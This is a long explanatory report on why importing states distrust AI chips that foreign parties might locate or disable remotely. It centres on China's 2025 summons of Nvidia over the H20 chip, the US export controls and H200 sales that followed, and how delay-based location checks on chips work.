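# Sovereign distrust of AI hardware that foreign parties could disable remotely

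## What does it mean for a foreign party to hold an AI chip's off switch?

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sells in China. The CAC cited unnamed American experts for its claim that Nvidia could already locate its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

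Whatever the truth about the H20, any government that runs hospitals or tax offices on imported AI chips faces the same worry. How serious that worry is depends on what the chips are, who can make them, and what still ties a chip to its maker after the sale.

### The chips and their makers

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models in data centres. It does a huge number of simple calculations at the same time, so it handles the arithmetic inside AI models better than an ordinary processor does. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and developers train the largest models on thousands of such chips at once.

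Few companies can make AI chips. The work takes some of the most sophisticated factory equipment in the world, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the specialised memory the chips need is scarce. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI through hardware, names only Samsung and Intel beside TSMC at the leading edge. Assessments of China's industry range from "generations behind" in key equipment to near parity with recent Western designs. A buyer who distrusts one supplier has few alternatives, most of which operate under the same government or its allies.

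The buyer owns the chip but depends on the maker for much of the software needed to run it. The maker supplies both the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, and the driver, the program the host computer uses to send work to the chip. The maker also updates both to fix faults and close security holes.

According to Ansari, the H100's security is based on cryptographic keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries a valid digital signature, so whoever controls the signing key decides which firmware it can run. This protects the owner by making it hard for a criminal to install altered firmware, but it also stops the owner from replacing the firmware with their own or removing a function that the maker has put in.

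*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed firmware updates that would add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. A chip sold without an off switch could therefore gain one later, through an update that its owner installed for other reasons.

### Export controls

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods may go abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system, which also covers software and technical knowledge. BIS has tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, though unevenly. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the purpose as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the computing power for the most capable AI models, for both military and civilian uses.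 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said in July 2025 that American chips must not train models that serve China's military and its censors.

The policy has changed often enough to make buyers nervous. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American limits, but the Trump administration blocked it in April 2025, then lifted the block about two weeks before the CAC's summons. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States.

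A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets remote use by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres, in any country, that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through third countries. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips sent there might be diverted, with an exception for many American-owned users. Chip users outside China are therefore also exposed to decisions in Washington.

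### Five powers over the same machines

A hypothetical health ministry runs 10,000 imported AI chips, which read hospital scans and train the ministry's own models on patient records. Most of the chips are in the ministry's data centre, and the rest are in a hall that a foreign cloud operator runs for it. Outsiders could hold five different powers over these chips, which public debate tends to treat as a single "kill switch" or "backdoor".

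| Power | Who could hold it | Would the ministry know? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where the chips are | The maker, through monitoring software; its government, through audits; the cloud operator, for chips in its own hall | Yes, if the tool is a declared one; otherwise only by catching the outgoing signal |
| Reading their data | The cloud operator, in part; the maker, its government or a thief of the signing key, through altered firmware | Probably not |
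| Refusing updates or repairs | The maker, by choice; its government, by export rule; the cloud operator, for its own hall | Yes, at the first refusal |
| Limiting where the chips work | The maker, through firmware; its government, by ordering the maker to do so; a thief of the keys | From the terms of sale, or else on first moving a chip |
| Stopping them | Whoever issues the chip's licence; the cloud operator, by closing the account; a thief of the keys | Always afterwards; beforehand only if someone has declared it |

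Location tracking looks like the mildest of these. Nvidia already offers software that reports where a customer's chips are, along with their power use and temperature, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. The ministry would keep its computing but lose the secrecy of its sites, which matters a good deal in wartime. It might also reveal what it uses the chips for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, across ten model designs, from signals such as power consumption and network traffic. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a user who disguises the work.

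A foreign party that read the ministry's data would breach patients' privacy and might also obtain the trained models. A cloud operator routinely sees billing facts, such as which chips were used, for how many hours and with how much traffic. The data is harder to reach because the H100 can run work inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. This gives the chips in the foreign hall real protection against the operator, but much less against Nvidia, whose keys and firmware secure the environment, or against anyone who has stolen those keys. The chips would keep working normally during a breach, so the ministry would have no obvious reason to look for one.

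The maker needs no special hardware to stop supplying updates and repairs. Its government also has a legal way to stop them, because the November 2026 rule covers software and technology related to the controlled chips, though whether a particular driver needs a licence depends on how BIS classifies it. Nothing happens on the first day, but over the following months security holes stay open and the ministry cannot replace boards that fail. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), about 7,700 of the 10,000 would be left after five years. The ministry would have time to look for another supplier, which it would not have under the more sudden powers.

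Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. Ansari describes one form, region locking, in which a chip loses its functions if nobody can verify its location. The ministry would notice little while its machines stayed put, but it could not move 2,000 chips to a backup site across the border, or lend them to a neighbouring country during an epidemic, without a foreign party's consent. The chips could also lose their functions if a location check failed for an innocent reason, such as a broken network link.

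A foreign party can stop the chips outright by sending a command or by letting a licence expire. Keeping its machines off the internet gives a ministry some protection against a command, which has to reach the chip, but none against an expiring licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this second design, offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a licence to do so. In a version from the research organisation RAND that Ansari reports, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 percent of its performance, so the ministry's 10,000 chips would do the work of 100.

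No such engineering is needed to cut off access to machines in the foreign data centre, because cloud operators can already suspend a customer's account. Ansari calls this practice widely used. The chip maker's government can also put pressure on the operator. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already provide significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

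A designer can keep these powers separate or link them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that offline licensing could give the checking party visibility without the power to block use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests linking the two by making licence renewal depend on the chip reporting its location or activity, so that a party with a right to this information could also stop the chip. CNAS's sample design has a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is current. The maker of such a chip could halt it by withholding an update, which would make the third power, otherwise slow, as abrupt as the fifth.

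The ministry also can't rely on experience to detect some of these powers. An outsider could read its data for years without leaving a trace in the ministry's own results. Chips with a hidden means of stopping them behave exactly like chips without one until somebody first uses it. After five years of faultless service, the ministry would know that nobody had chosen to stop its chips, but it would still know very little about whether anybody could.

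### Backdoors and disclosed controls

A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal access controls. A disclosed control is one that the buyer knows about from the contract, the manual or the law. CNAS put its proposal for operating licences in the second group, arguing that they need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Nvidia's company statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes a slightly different distinction. It objects to controls that can disable chips "without user knowledge and consent", and contrasts them with optional software that the user controls.

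If a foreign regulator openly issues the ministry's licences and may let them lapse, the ministry can't complain of a backdoor. But its chips still have a kill switch, meaning a way for someone other than the user to make them stop or work worse. Because the ministry knows about the switch, it can plan for its use by keeping spare machines or buying from someone else, but once the chips are in place, the regulator can use the switch without the ministry's consent.

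Nvidia's location software is a current example. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported that, during testing, Nvidia described location checks as something customers could opt into. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for non-US "neocloud" providers, firms that specialise in renting out AI computing, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool was public knowledge on both dates, but the later announcement removed the choice, at least for those providers. If the foreign hall in the example belonged to one of them, the operator would have to accept the tool whether or not the ministry approved.

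Disclosing a switch also does not prevent theft of its signing key. In its statement, Nvidia calls built-in switches "a gift to hackers", and on this narrow point the argument holds for both open and secret switches, because a chip can verify the signature on a command or licence but not whether the signer was entitled to the key.

### Why AI safety researchers want such switches

The same capability that alarms an importing state appeals to people who worry about dangerous AI. If a common way of building AI turned out to produce systems that seek power, governments might want to halt that work everywhere at once, which would mean stopping chips in many countries. Ansari describes a proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine caps on how many calculations a chip may perform with offline licensing and a register of chips. Belfield's scheme, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation,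 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), includes a treaty for advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One option under it is a co-processor on each chip that needs a continuing signed certificate from a counterparty. Under *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the power to set a chip's rules could rest with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states.

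All of these depend on states accepting hardware that somebody else can restrain. Ansari judges that remote disablement still needs technical research, but that the main objection to it is political, because it would concentrate control in a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, and importing states will resist. A halt would not reach a state that refuses such chips or builds its own without the switch. The nuclear precedent offers only partial help, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities with the consent of the states that signed up to it and has no power to shut down a reactor remotely.

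## What did China accuse Nvidia of in 2025, and what followed?

Nvidia developed the H20, a weaker version of the H100, after the United States tightened export limits in late 2023. It sold the chip to Chinese customers for about a year and a half, and Chinese regulators do not seem to have publicly raised security concerns about it in that time.

The American government was the first to interrupt Nvidia's H20 sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need an export licence to ship the chips there "for the indefinite future", which amounted to a ban. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reported that the company wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold H20s in May and estimated that it lost another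 $2.5 billion in sales in a single quarter. China had accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue the year before.

The ban lasted three months. Asia Times says it ended as part of a deal reached in London on 9 June, in which China would resume shipments of rare earth minerals and the United States would release the H20, chip-design software and aircraft engine parts. China's Ministry of Commerce denied asking for the H20, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

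American officials then explained the decision in terms that made it hard for China to welcome the chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best product and that the aim was to keep the Chinese "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the sales would "deprive Huawei", China's leading maker of AI chips, of a giant share of its home market. A few days after the summons, *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, used these remarks against Washington.

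On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that some foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips. Two days later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on the 28th and 29th. Reuters reported on the 29th that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion. The CAC summoned Nvidia on the 31st.

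### The CAC's statement

The CAC's statement is four sentences long in Geopolitechs' translation. In the first, the CAC wrote that Nvidia's chips had recently "been exposed for having serious security issues", without identifying who had exposed them or naming a flaw, a firmware version or an incident. Any support for the claim has to come from the next two sentences.

The second sentence is accurate. American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster brought a version to the House. Congress had not passed it. The bill suggests that the H20 had no working location check, since legislators rarely need to compel a company to install something that is already there. But the AI Action Plan referred to "new and existing location verification features", so someone in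 the White House apparently believed that some chips already had them.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said American AI experts had revealed that the technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" of Nvidia's chips were already mature. The German technology site heise, in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), knew of no confirmation of this claim and could not tell which experts the CAC meant.

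The best lead on the source of the expert claim comes from Chinese state television. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) set the claim beside a remark by Foster, a former particle physicist, that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. CGTN did not identify Foster as the CAC's source. If he was the source, his remark supports only the part of the claim about tracking. The closest American text on remote shutdown is probably the CNAS proposal for operating licences, but it is not evidence that anyone had added one to the H20.

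The meaning of the accusation also depends on the translation. In the Reuters version that TRT World carried, Nvidia's chips "have" mature tracking and shutdown technologies, which is an accusation about a product on sale. Geopolitechs' version says only that the technologies are mature. That could mean that engineers know how to build them, which is closer to a forecast.

The CAC invoked the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law to require Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting materials. Geopolitechs identifies one article in each law that lets officials summon a company once they have discovered a significant risk. By using these powers, the CAC implied that it had found such a risk, but it did not say what it was.

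A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that might follow are trivial for Nvidia. A firm that refuses to fix a security defect risks a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater threat. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese firms grew wary of buying them. The CAC did not announce a review of Nvidia in July 2025, but the Micron case was well known in the industry.

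No Chinese body appears to have published technical evidence for the allegation. Even experts who welcomed the summons spoke conditionally. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said Nvidia would be digging its own grave if its chips really had backdoor risks. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, said tracking was technically viable and predicted severe damage to Nvidia if the company really did it. Both remarks appear in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a reprint from China Daily. The columnist Wang Xinxi went a little further, writing that Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking, but his argument rested on the chips having encrypted data areas where a backdoor could sit, which shows only that there was an opportunity to add one.

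Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the announcement. The consultant Paul Triolo said the announcement's lack of detail made him sceptical that there was a deliberate backdoor, according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). The CAC does not seem to have announced whether it was satisfied with the materials it demanded.

### Commentary, guidance and trackers

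On 1 August, newspapers around the world reported that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's flagship newspaper, had attacked Nvidia in a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" The commentary demanded "convincing security proofs", according to teiss' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*, but did not specify what would count as proof.

The commentary never ran in the printed paper. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, traced it to a WeChat account belonging to the paper's commentary section. Its author, a young editor named Meng Fanzhe, also recorded a video version and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". Commentaries in the print edition represent the leadership's views, so publishing on WeChat instead left Beijing free to drop the matter later. On 10 August, another WeChat account, affiliated with the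 state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow Nvidia chips to be shut down remotely. The account also gave other reasons not to buy the H20, complaining that it was neither advanced nor good for the environment, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

Meanwhile, officials were advising companies more directly in private. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work. The report relies on anonymous sources, but it fits what came later. The reported notices also undercut George Chen's forecast in *For Nvidia* (2025), written just after the summons, that H20 sales would stay strong among China's big technology companies.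 Chen is an analyst who advises clients of the consultancy The Asia Group.

In the same month, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Edition's *Nvidia's H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025). The deal gave Chinese officials another reason for suspicion, because the US government now had a financial stake in a chip that Beijing was calling a security risk.

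Reuters also reported in August that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they suspected were at risk of diversion to China. The trackers were separate devices that travelled with the goods and could not stop a chip from working. They were aimed at smuggling, not at companies buying the H20 legally. They prove nothing about the CAC's specific claim about the H20, but they showed that American officials were willing to hide trackers in shipments of AI hardware without telling the buyer, which a Chinese official could reasonably find alarming.

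On September 15, Chinese regulators announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Chan (2025), in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*, noted that the announcement came during another round of trade talks. The same week, the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this chip, like the H20, to stay within the American limits. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several firms had planned to buy tens of thousands of them.

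In October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at an investor event that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang was lobbying Washington at the time for permission to sell better chips, and the figures supported his case. Still, both governments had separately acted to stop sales of the H20 within six months.

### The H200

The dispute then moved to a stronger chip, the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100. The United States had barred H200 exports to China, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales. In January 2026 his administration began reviewing applications case by case, subject to security conditions. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, explains that the United States collects its 25 percent charge as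 an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where they incur the tariff, before sending them to China, a route that a buyer worried about tampering would be unlikely to choose.

By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster.

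Beijing was now slower than Washington to allow sales. It reportedly approved some H200 purchases in January 2026. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. That month, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited quantities for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, the running of trained models for users.

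The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August under individual import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Scarcity had pushed the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s above 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier.

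The anonymous estimate of 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip cost about $35,000 (the unofficial price a year earlier, including its share of the server), those sales would amount to roughly 70,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $21 billion. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales in that quarter, or the estimate is too high. The 70,000 figure is closer to the few tens of thousands of chips that companies reportedly received.

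Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast, without explaining why or saying whether the halt was permanent. So as of December 2026, Nvidia is not using its American licence to sell the H200.

Beijing has not published a general rule, so Chinese policy at that point has to be inferred from reports. Officials discourage Nvidia chips in government and security work, license H200 imports case by case, and have not approved them in bulk. They seem to tolerate the chips for training, where Chinese alternatives are weakest. It is less clear how they will treat weaker Nvidia products. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, far more than the H200 sales.

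### The move to domestic chips

Chinese companies were already shifting money to local suppliers by July, when *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (Li, 2026) reported the change. The American rule on remote access in November gave them a stronger reason to do so. Chinese developers had usually obtained computing that they could not import by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in South-east Asia. The start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing this access could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year.

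On 2 December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were redirecting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers. According to *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), Huawei should remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, and more money may go to Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance is putting more into its own designs while still buying from Huawei and the Chinese firm Cambricon.

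The companies had not settled the amounts, and they may struggle to spend the money because Chinese factories can't meet demand. The American rules also restrict Chinese designers' access to TSMC and Samsung, and TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders. Tencent expects to spend less overall in 2027 than in 2026, according to one source. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China."

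### Why did Beijing do it?

Observers have explained China's campaign against Nvidia as a negotiating tactic, as help for Chinese chipmakers, and as a sincere response to a security threat. These motives can coexist, and different parts of the Chinese government may hold different ones. But each would lead to different behaviour, so China's actions over the past year and a half can help test these explanations.

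The timing supports the view that China was bargaining. The summons came two days after the Stockholm talks, and the antitrust finding came in the middle of the September round. China could also easily withdraw each step, since the meeting carried no penalty, the WeChat post was not quite a *People's Daily* commentary, and the finding was only preliminary. Chen read the summons as a signal to a domestic audience and as a way for China to present itself as a buyer who could walk away. If Washington regarded the H20 as a concession to be exchanged for rare earths, calling the chip dangerous may also have reduced how much China had to offer in return.

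Bargaining explains much less of Beijing's behavior in 2026. If Beijing was holding out for a better chip, it got one in December 2025, and the reported approval in January was the natural time to close the deal. Instead, the government let in a small number of chips and left the rest in Hong Kong while American officials hurried to approve more. Beijing may have held back purchases to get something else, such as relief from the controls on chipmaking equipment, but nothing in the public record shows such an offer.

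Support for domestic chipmakers explains more of this. Lutnick and Sacks had said openly that the H20 was meant to hold back Huawei, so refusing it was an obvious response. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argued early on that the American hope of keeping China dependent on US technology conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. The RTX Pro 6000D order also fits this explanation, because the CAC acted against a second chip without any public allegation that it contained a backdoor.

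The best evidence for this reading is the split between training and inference. A government that wants its own chip industry to grow without crippling its AI companies would let in foreign chips where local ones fall short and reserve the rest of the market for domestic makers. On this view, the January approval was consistent with that policy because it allowed only a limited supply, and the later limits show how little Beijing meant to let in.

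Industrial policy as an explanation has two problems. First, Chinese chipmakers could not fill the gap that the policy opened, so beyond a certain point refusing H200s deprived Chinese AI companies of computing power without increasing Huawei's sales. Second, it does not explain why the CAC chose to talk about kill switches when it could have discouraged the H20 quietly, as it did the RTX Pro 6000D. Most likely, a security allegation gave companies a reason to comply that an appeal to support national industry would not have. In a note that has since disappeared, ICwise, a Chinese semiconductor research firm, interpreted the CAC's inquiry partly as a reminder not to rely on a single chip.

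China's fear of a remote shutdown deserves more credit than the thin statement of 31 July suggests. The Ministry of State Security had given its warning ten days earlier, and the August notices were strictest where a hidden switch would do the most harm. People close to the CAC told Chen the concern was that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely. This would explain why the CAC summoned Nvidia when it did, after a year and a half of sales. The H20 had not changed, but Congress was now considering a bill to require tracking. ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips* paraphrases a Chinese commentator who compared buying the H20 to buying a lock from a seller who keeps the master key.

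Even the inference rule fits this view. Switching off the chips that train a model would delay its developer, whereas switching off the chips that run it would take down every service that relies on it. The rule therefore fits both the industrial and the security explanation, and doesn't show which is correct.

Other Chinese decisions are hard to reconcile with a fear of remote shutdown. Requiring a company to keep most of its H200s outside the mainland makes them easier for Washington to cut off, as the November rule soon showed. The requirement would make sense as a protection against spying, since it keeps American hardware off Chinese networks, but it increases the risk of a shutdown. A regulator that wanted to know whether the H20 was safe would also be expected to tell Nvidia what evidence would clear it, but the CAC never did so publicly. And if officials believed that Nvidia could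 switch off its chips, it is odd that they let the country's largest internet companies install tens of thousands of them.

The record best supports the view that China feared depending on American chips, whether or not they contained a backdoor. The US government stopped H20 sales overnight in April 2025, and in November 2026 it restricted the rental of chips that Chinese companies were already using abroad. It did both through public regulations. After the first of these, a Chinese official would have had good reason to favour Huawei and to treat each American concession as temporary, even without believing that the H20 had hidden switches.

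## Can AI chips be located or disabled from a distance?

Chip tracking is now fairly close to mature and remote shutdown is less developed, though the CAC's statement of July 2025 described them as equally mature. Researchers have located AI chips to within a few dozen kilometres by timing signals over the internet, and Nvidia distributes software that reports where its customers' chips are. Methods for remotely shutting down a chip that a customer holds still exist mostly as published designs, although chips already on sale contain several of the parts those designs require.

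### How a timed reply gives a location

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip in a data centre. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls, and faking them costs as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on which many later proposals build. The institute preferred delay-based verification, which relies on no signal travelling faster than light.

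The check starts when a landmark, a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in private key and returns the result. The signature confirms that the reply came from that chip, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. The number changes each time, so an old reply can't be reused.

Most AI chips can't run this exchange on their own, so the server's ordinary processor has to handle the messages. An undated proposal, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would let that processor relay the chip's signed replies but not produce its own. Each landmark would repeat the measurement, typically 20 times, and keep the shortest result, because network congestion can only make a chip look farther away.

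If the round trip takes t milliseconds and the signal covers v kilometres per millisecond, the distance d between chip and landmark has an upper limit:

d ≤ v × t / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal going out and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 6 milliseconds. The signal averaged at most 3 milliseconds each way, so at the speed of light in optical fiber, the chip is within about 600 km. That range includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, but the limit would rise only to 900 km, which still excludes mainland China.

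A slow reply is much less informative, because internet traffic seldom takes the straightest route and equipment along the way delays it. IAPS worked through two cases using measured internet delays and a landmark in Osaka. For a chip in Tokyo, the one-way delay was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and rules out China. For a chip that a buyer had resold to Shanghai, the delay was 24.24 milliseconds. That only puts the chip within 4,848 km, more than three times the real distance, and a circle of that radius covers all of Japan and most of China. IAPS also found that signals between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than signals between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A regulator can therefore clear a chip that replies quickly, but would need to investigate further if the reply is slow.

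Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Estimates of how many landmarks the world would need have grown. IAPS thought that several dozen would be enough to catch smuggling, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* puts the number at 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a matching budget of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, plus less than $1 million for the firmware. Even the highest of these estimates is a small sum for Nvidia.

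The check works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network. Chips in a warehouse can't respond to a landmark, so a regulator wouldn't learn of a diversion during shipping until the chips failed to appear where they should.

Sources disagree somewhat about how well the method resists cheating. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), published by the location-technology company GeoComply with an advocacy group, says that making a chip appear closer than it is would be physically impossible, but GeoComply has a commercial interest in the answer. IAPS accepts that a capable opponent could defeat the check, as do Avellar and Grunewald, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the secrecy of the chip's private key as the main security issue. IAPS makes a more modest and more convincing case for the method, comparing location checks to a spam filter,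 which stops most of what it should and makes the rest more expensive.

### Tests on real chips

Advocates of location checks cite the H100 more than any other chip, but its test is thinly documented. Avellar and Grunewald call it a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. Transformer adds that the demonstration used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks, which suggests that a full system might not need dedicated servers. Neither source gives a figure for accuracy. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, attributes country-level precision to delay-based checks in general, not to this test specifically. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an H100 can take part in a delay-based check, but it shows little about how precisely anyone could locate the chip.

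Better measurements exist for other Nvidia chips. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) wanted to help cloud customers who suspect that their rented chip isn't where the provider claims. They rented five chips and, for three of the machines, compared the claimed site with false ones around the world.

In their first attempt, a machine in Sofia measured its own delay to 30 landmarks. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which was small enough to reject nine false sites, including Mumbai and New York, but not to reject Reykjavik. In the second, they reversed the direction and had 169 small measuring devices around the world contact a B200, a much newer chip than the H100. They discarded one device whose reading was physically impossible. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false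 sites. The nearest device got its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, so by the formula above the chip was at most 79 km from it.

The same method was less accurate for an older chip, the V100, at 270 km, because the nearest reliable device was farther away. Accuracy seems to depend far more on having a landmark nearby than on the chip.

Alpay and Alpay did all this without Nvidia's keys. To identify a chip, they ran a small program that timed how long each part of the chip took to reach different areas of memory. The pattern of timings hardly changed over six hours of heavy use, and they used it to tell two chips apart without error. But the chips were different models, so this is weak evidence that the method could tell apart two H100s from the same batch. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) pursues a similar idea. For an importing state, this work means that the maker isn't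 the only party able to locate a chip. Anyone who can run a program on it and reach it over the internet can estimate its location reasonably well.

Ordinary computers on the internet can be located with similar precision. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service, focused on the United States, that located machines to within 100 km across much of the area tested. A location check would therefore probably reveal the country, and perhaps the city, of the health ministry in the earlier example, but not its building unless a landmark is very close.

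A ministry could, in theory, show that a chip is in an allowed area without revealing even the city. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a scheme in which the chip would work out its own position and sign only the statement that it is inside the area. The chip would need hardware that doesn't exist yet. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft internet standard for cloud computing, uses a cryptographic proof for the same purpose.

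### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia had its own version of the timing check by late 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder, the software timed the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers and was about as accurate as other internet-based location services.

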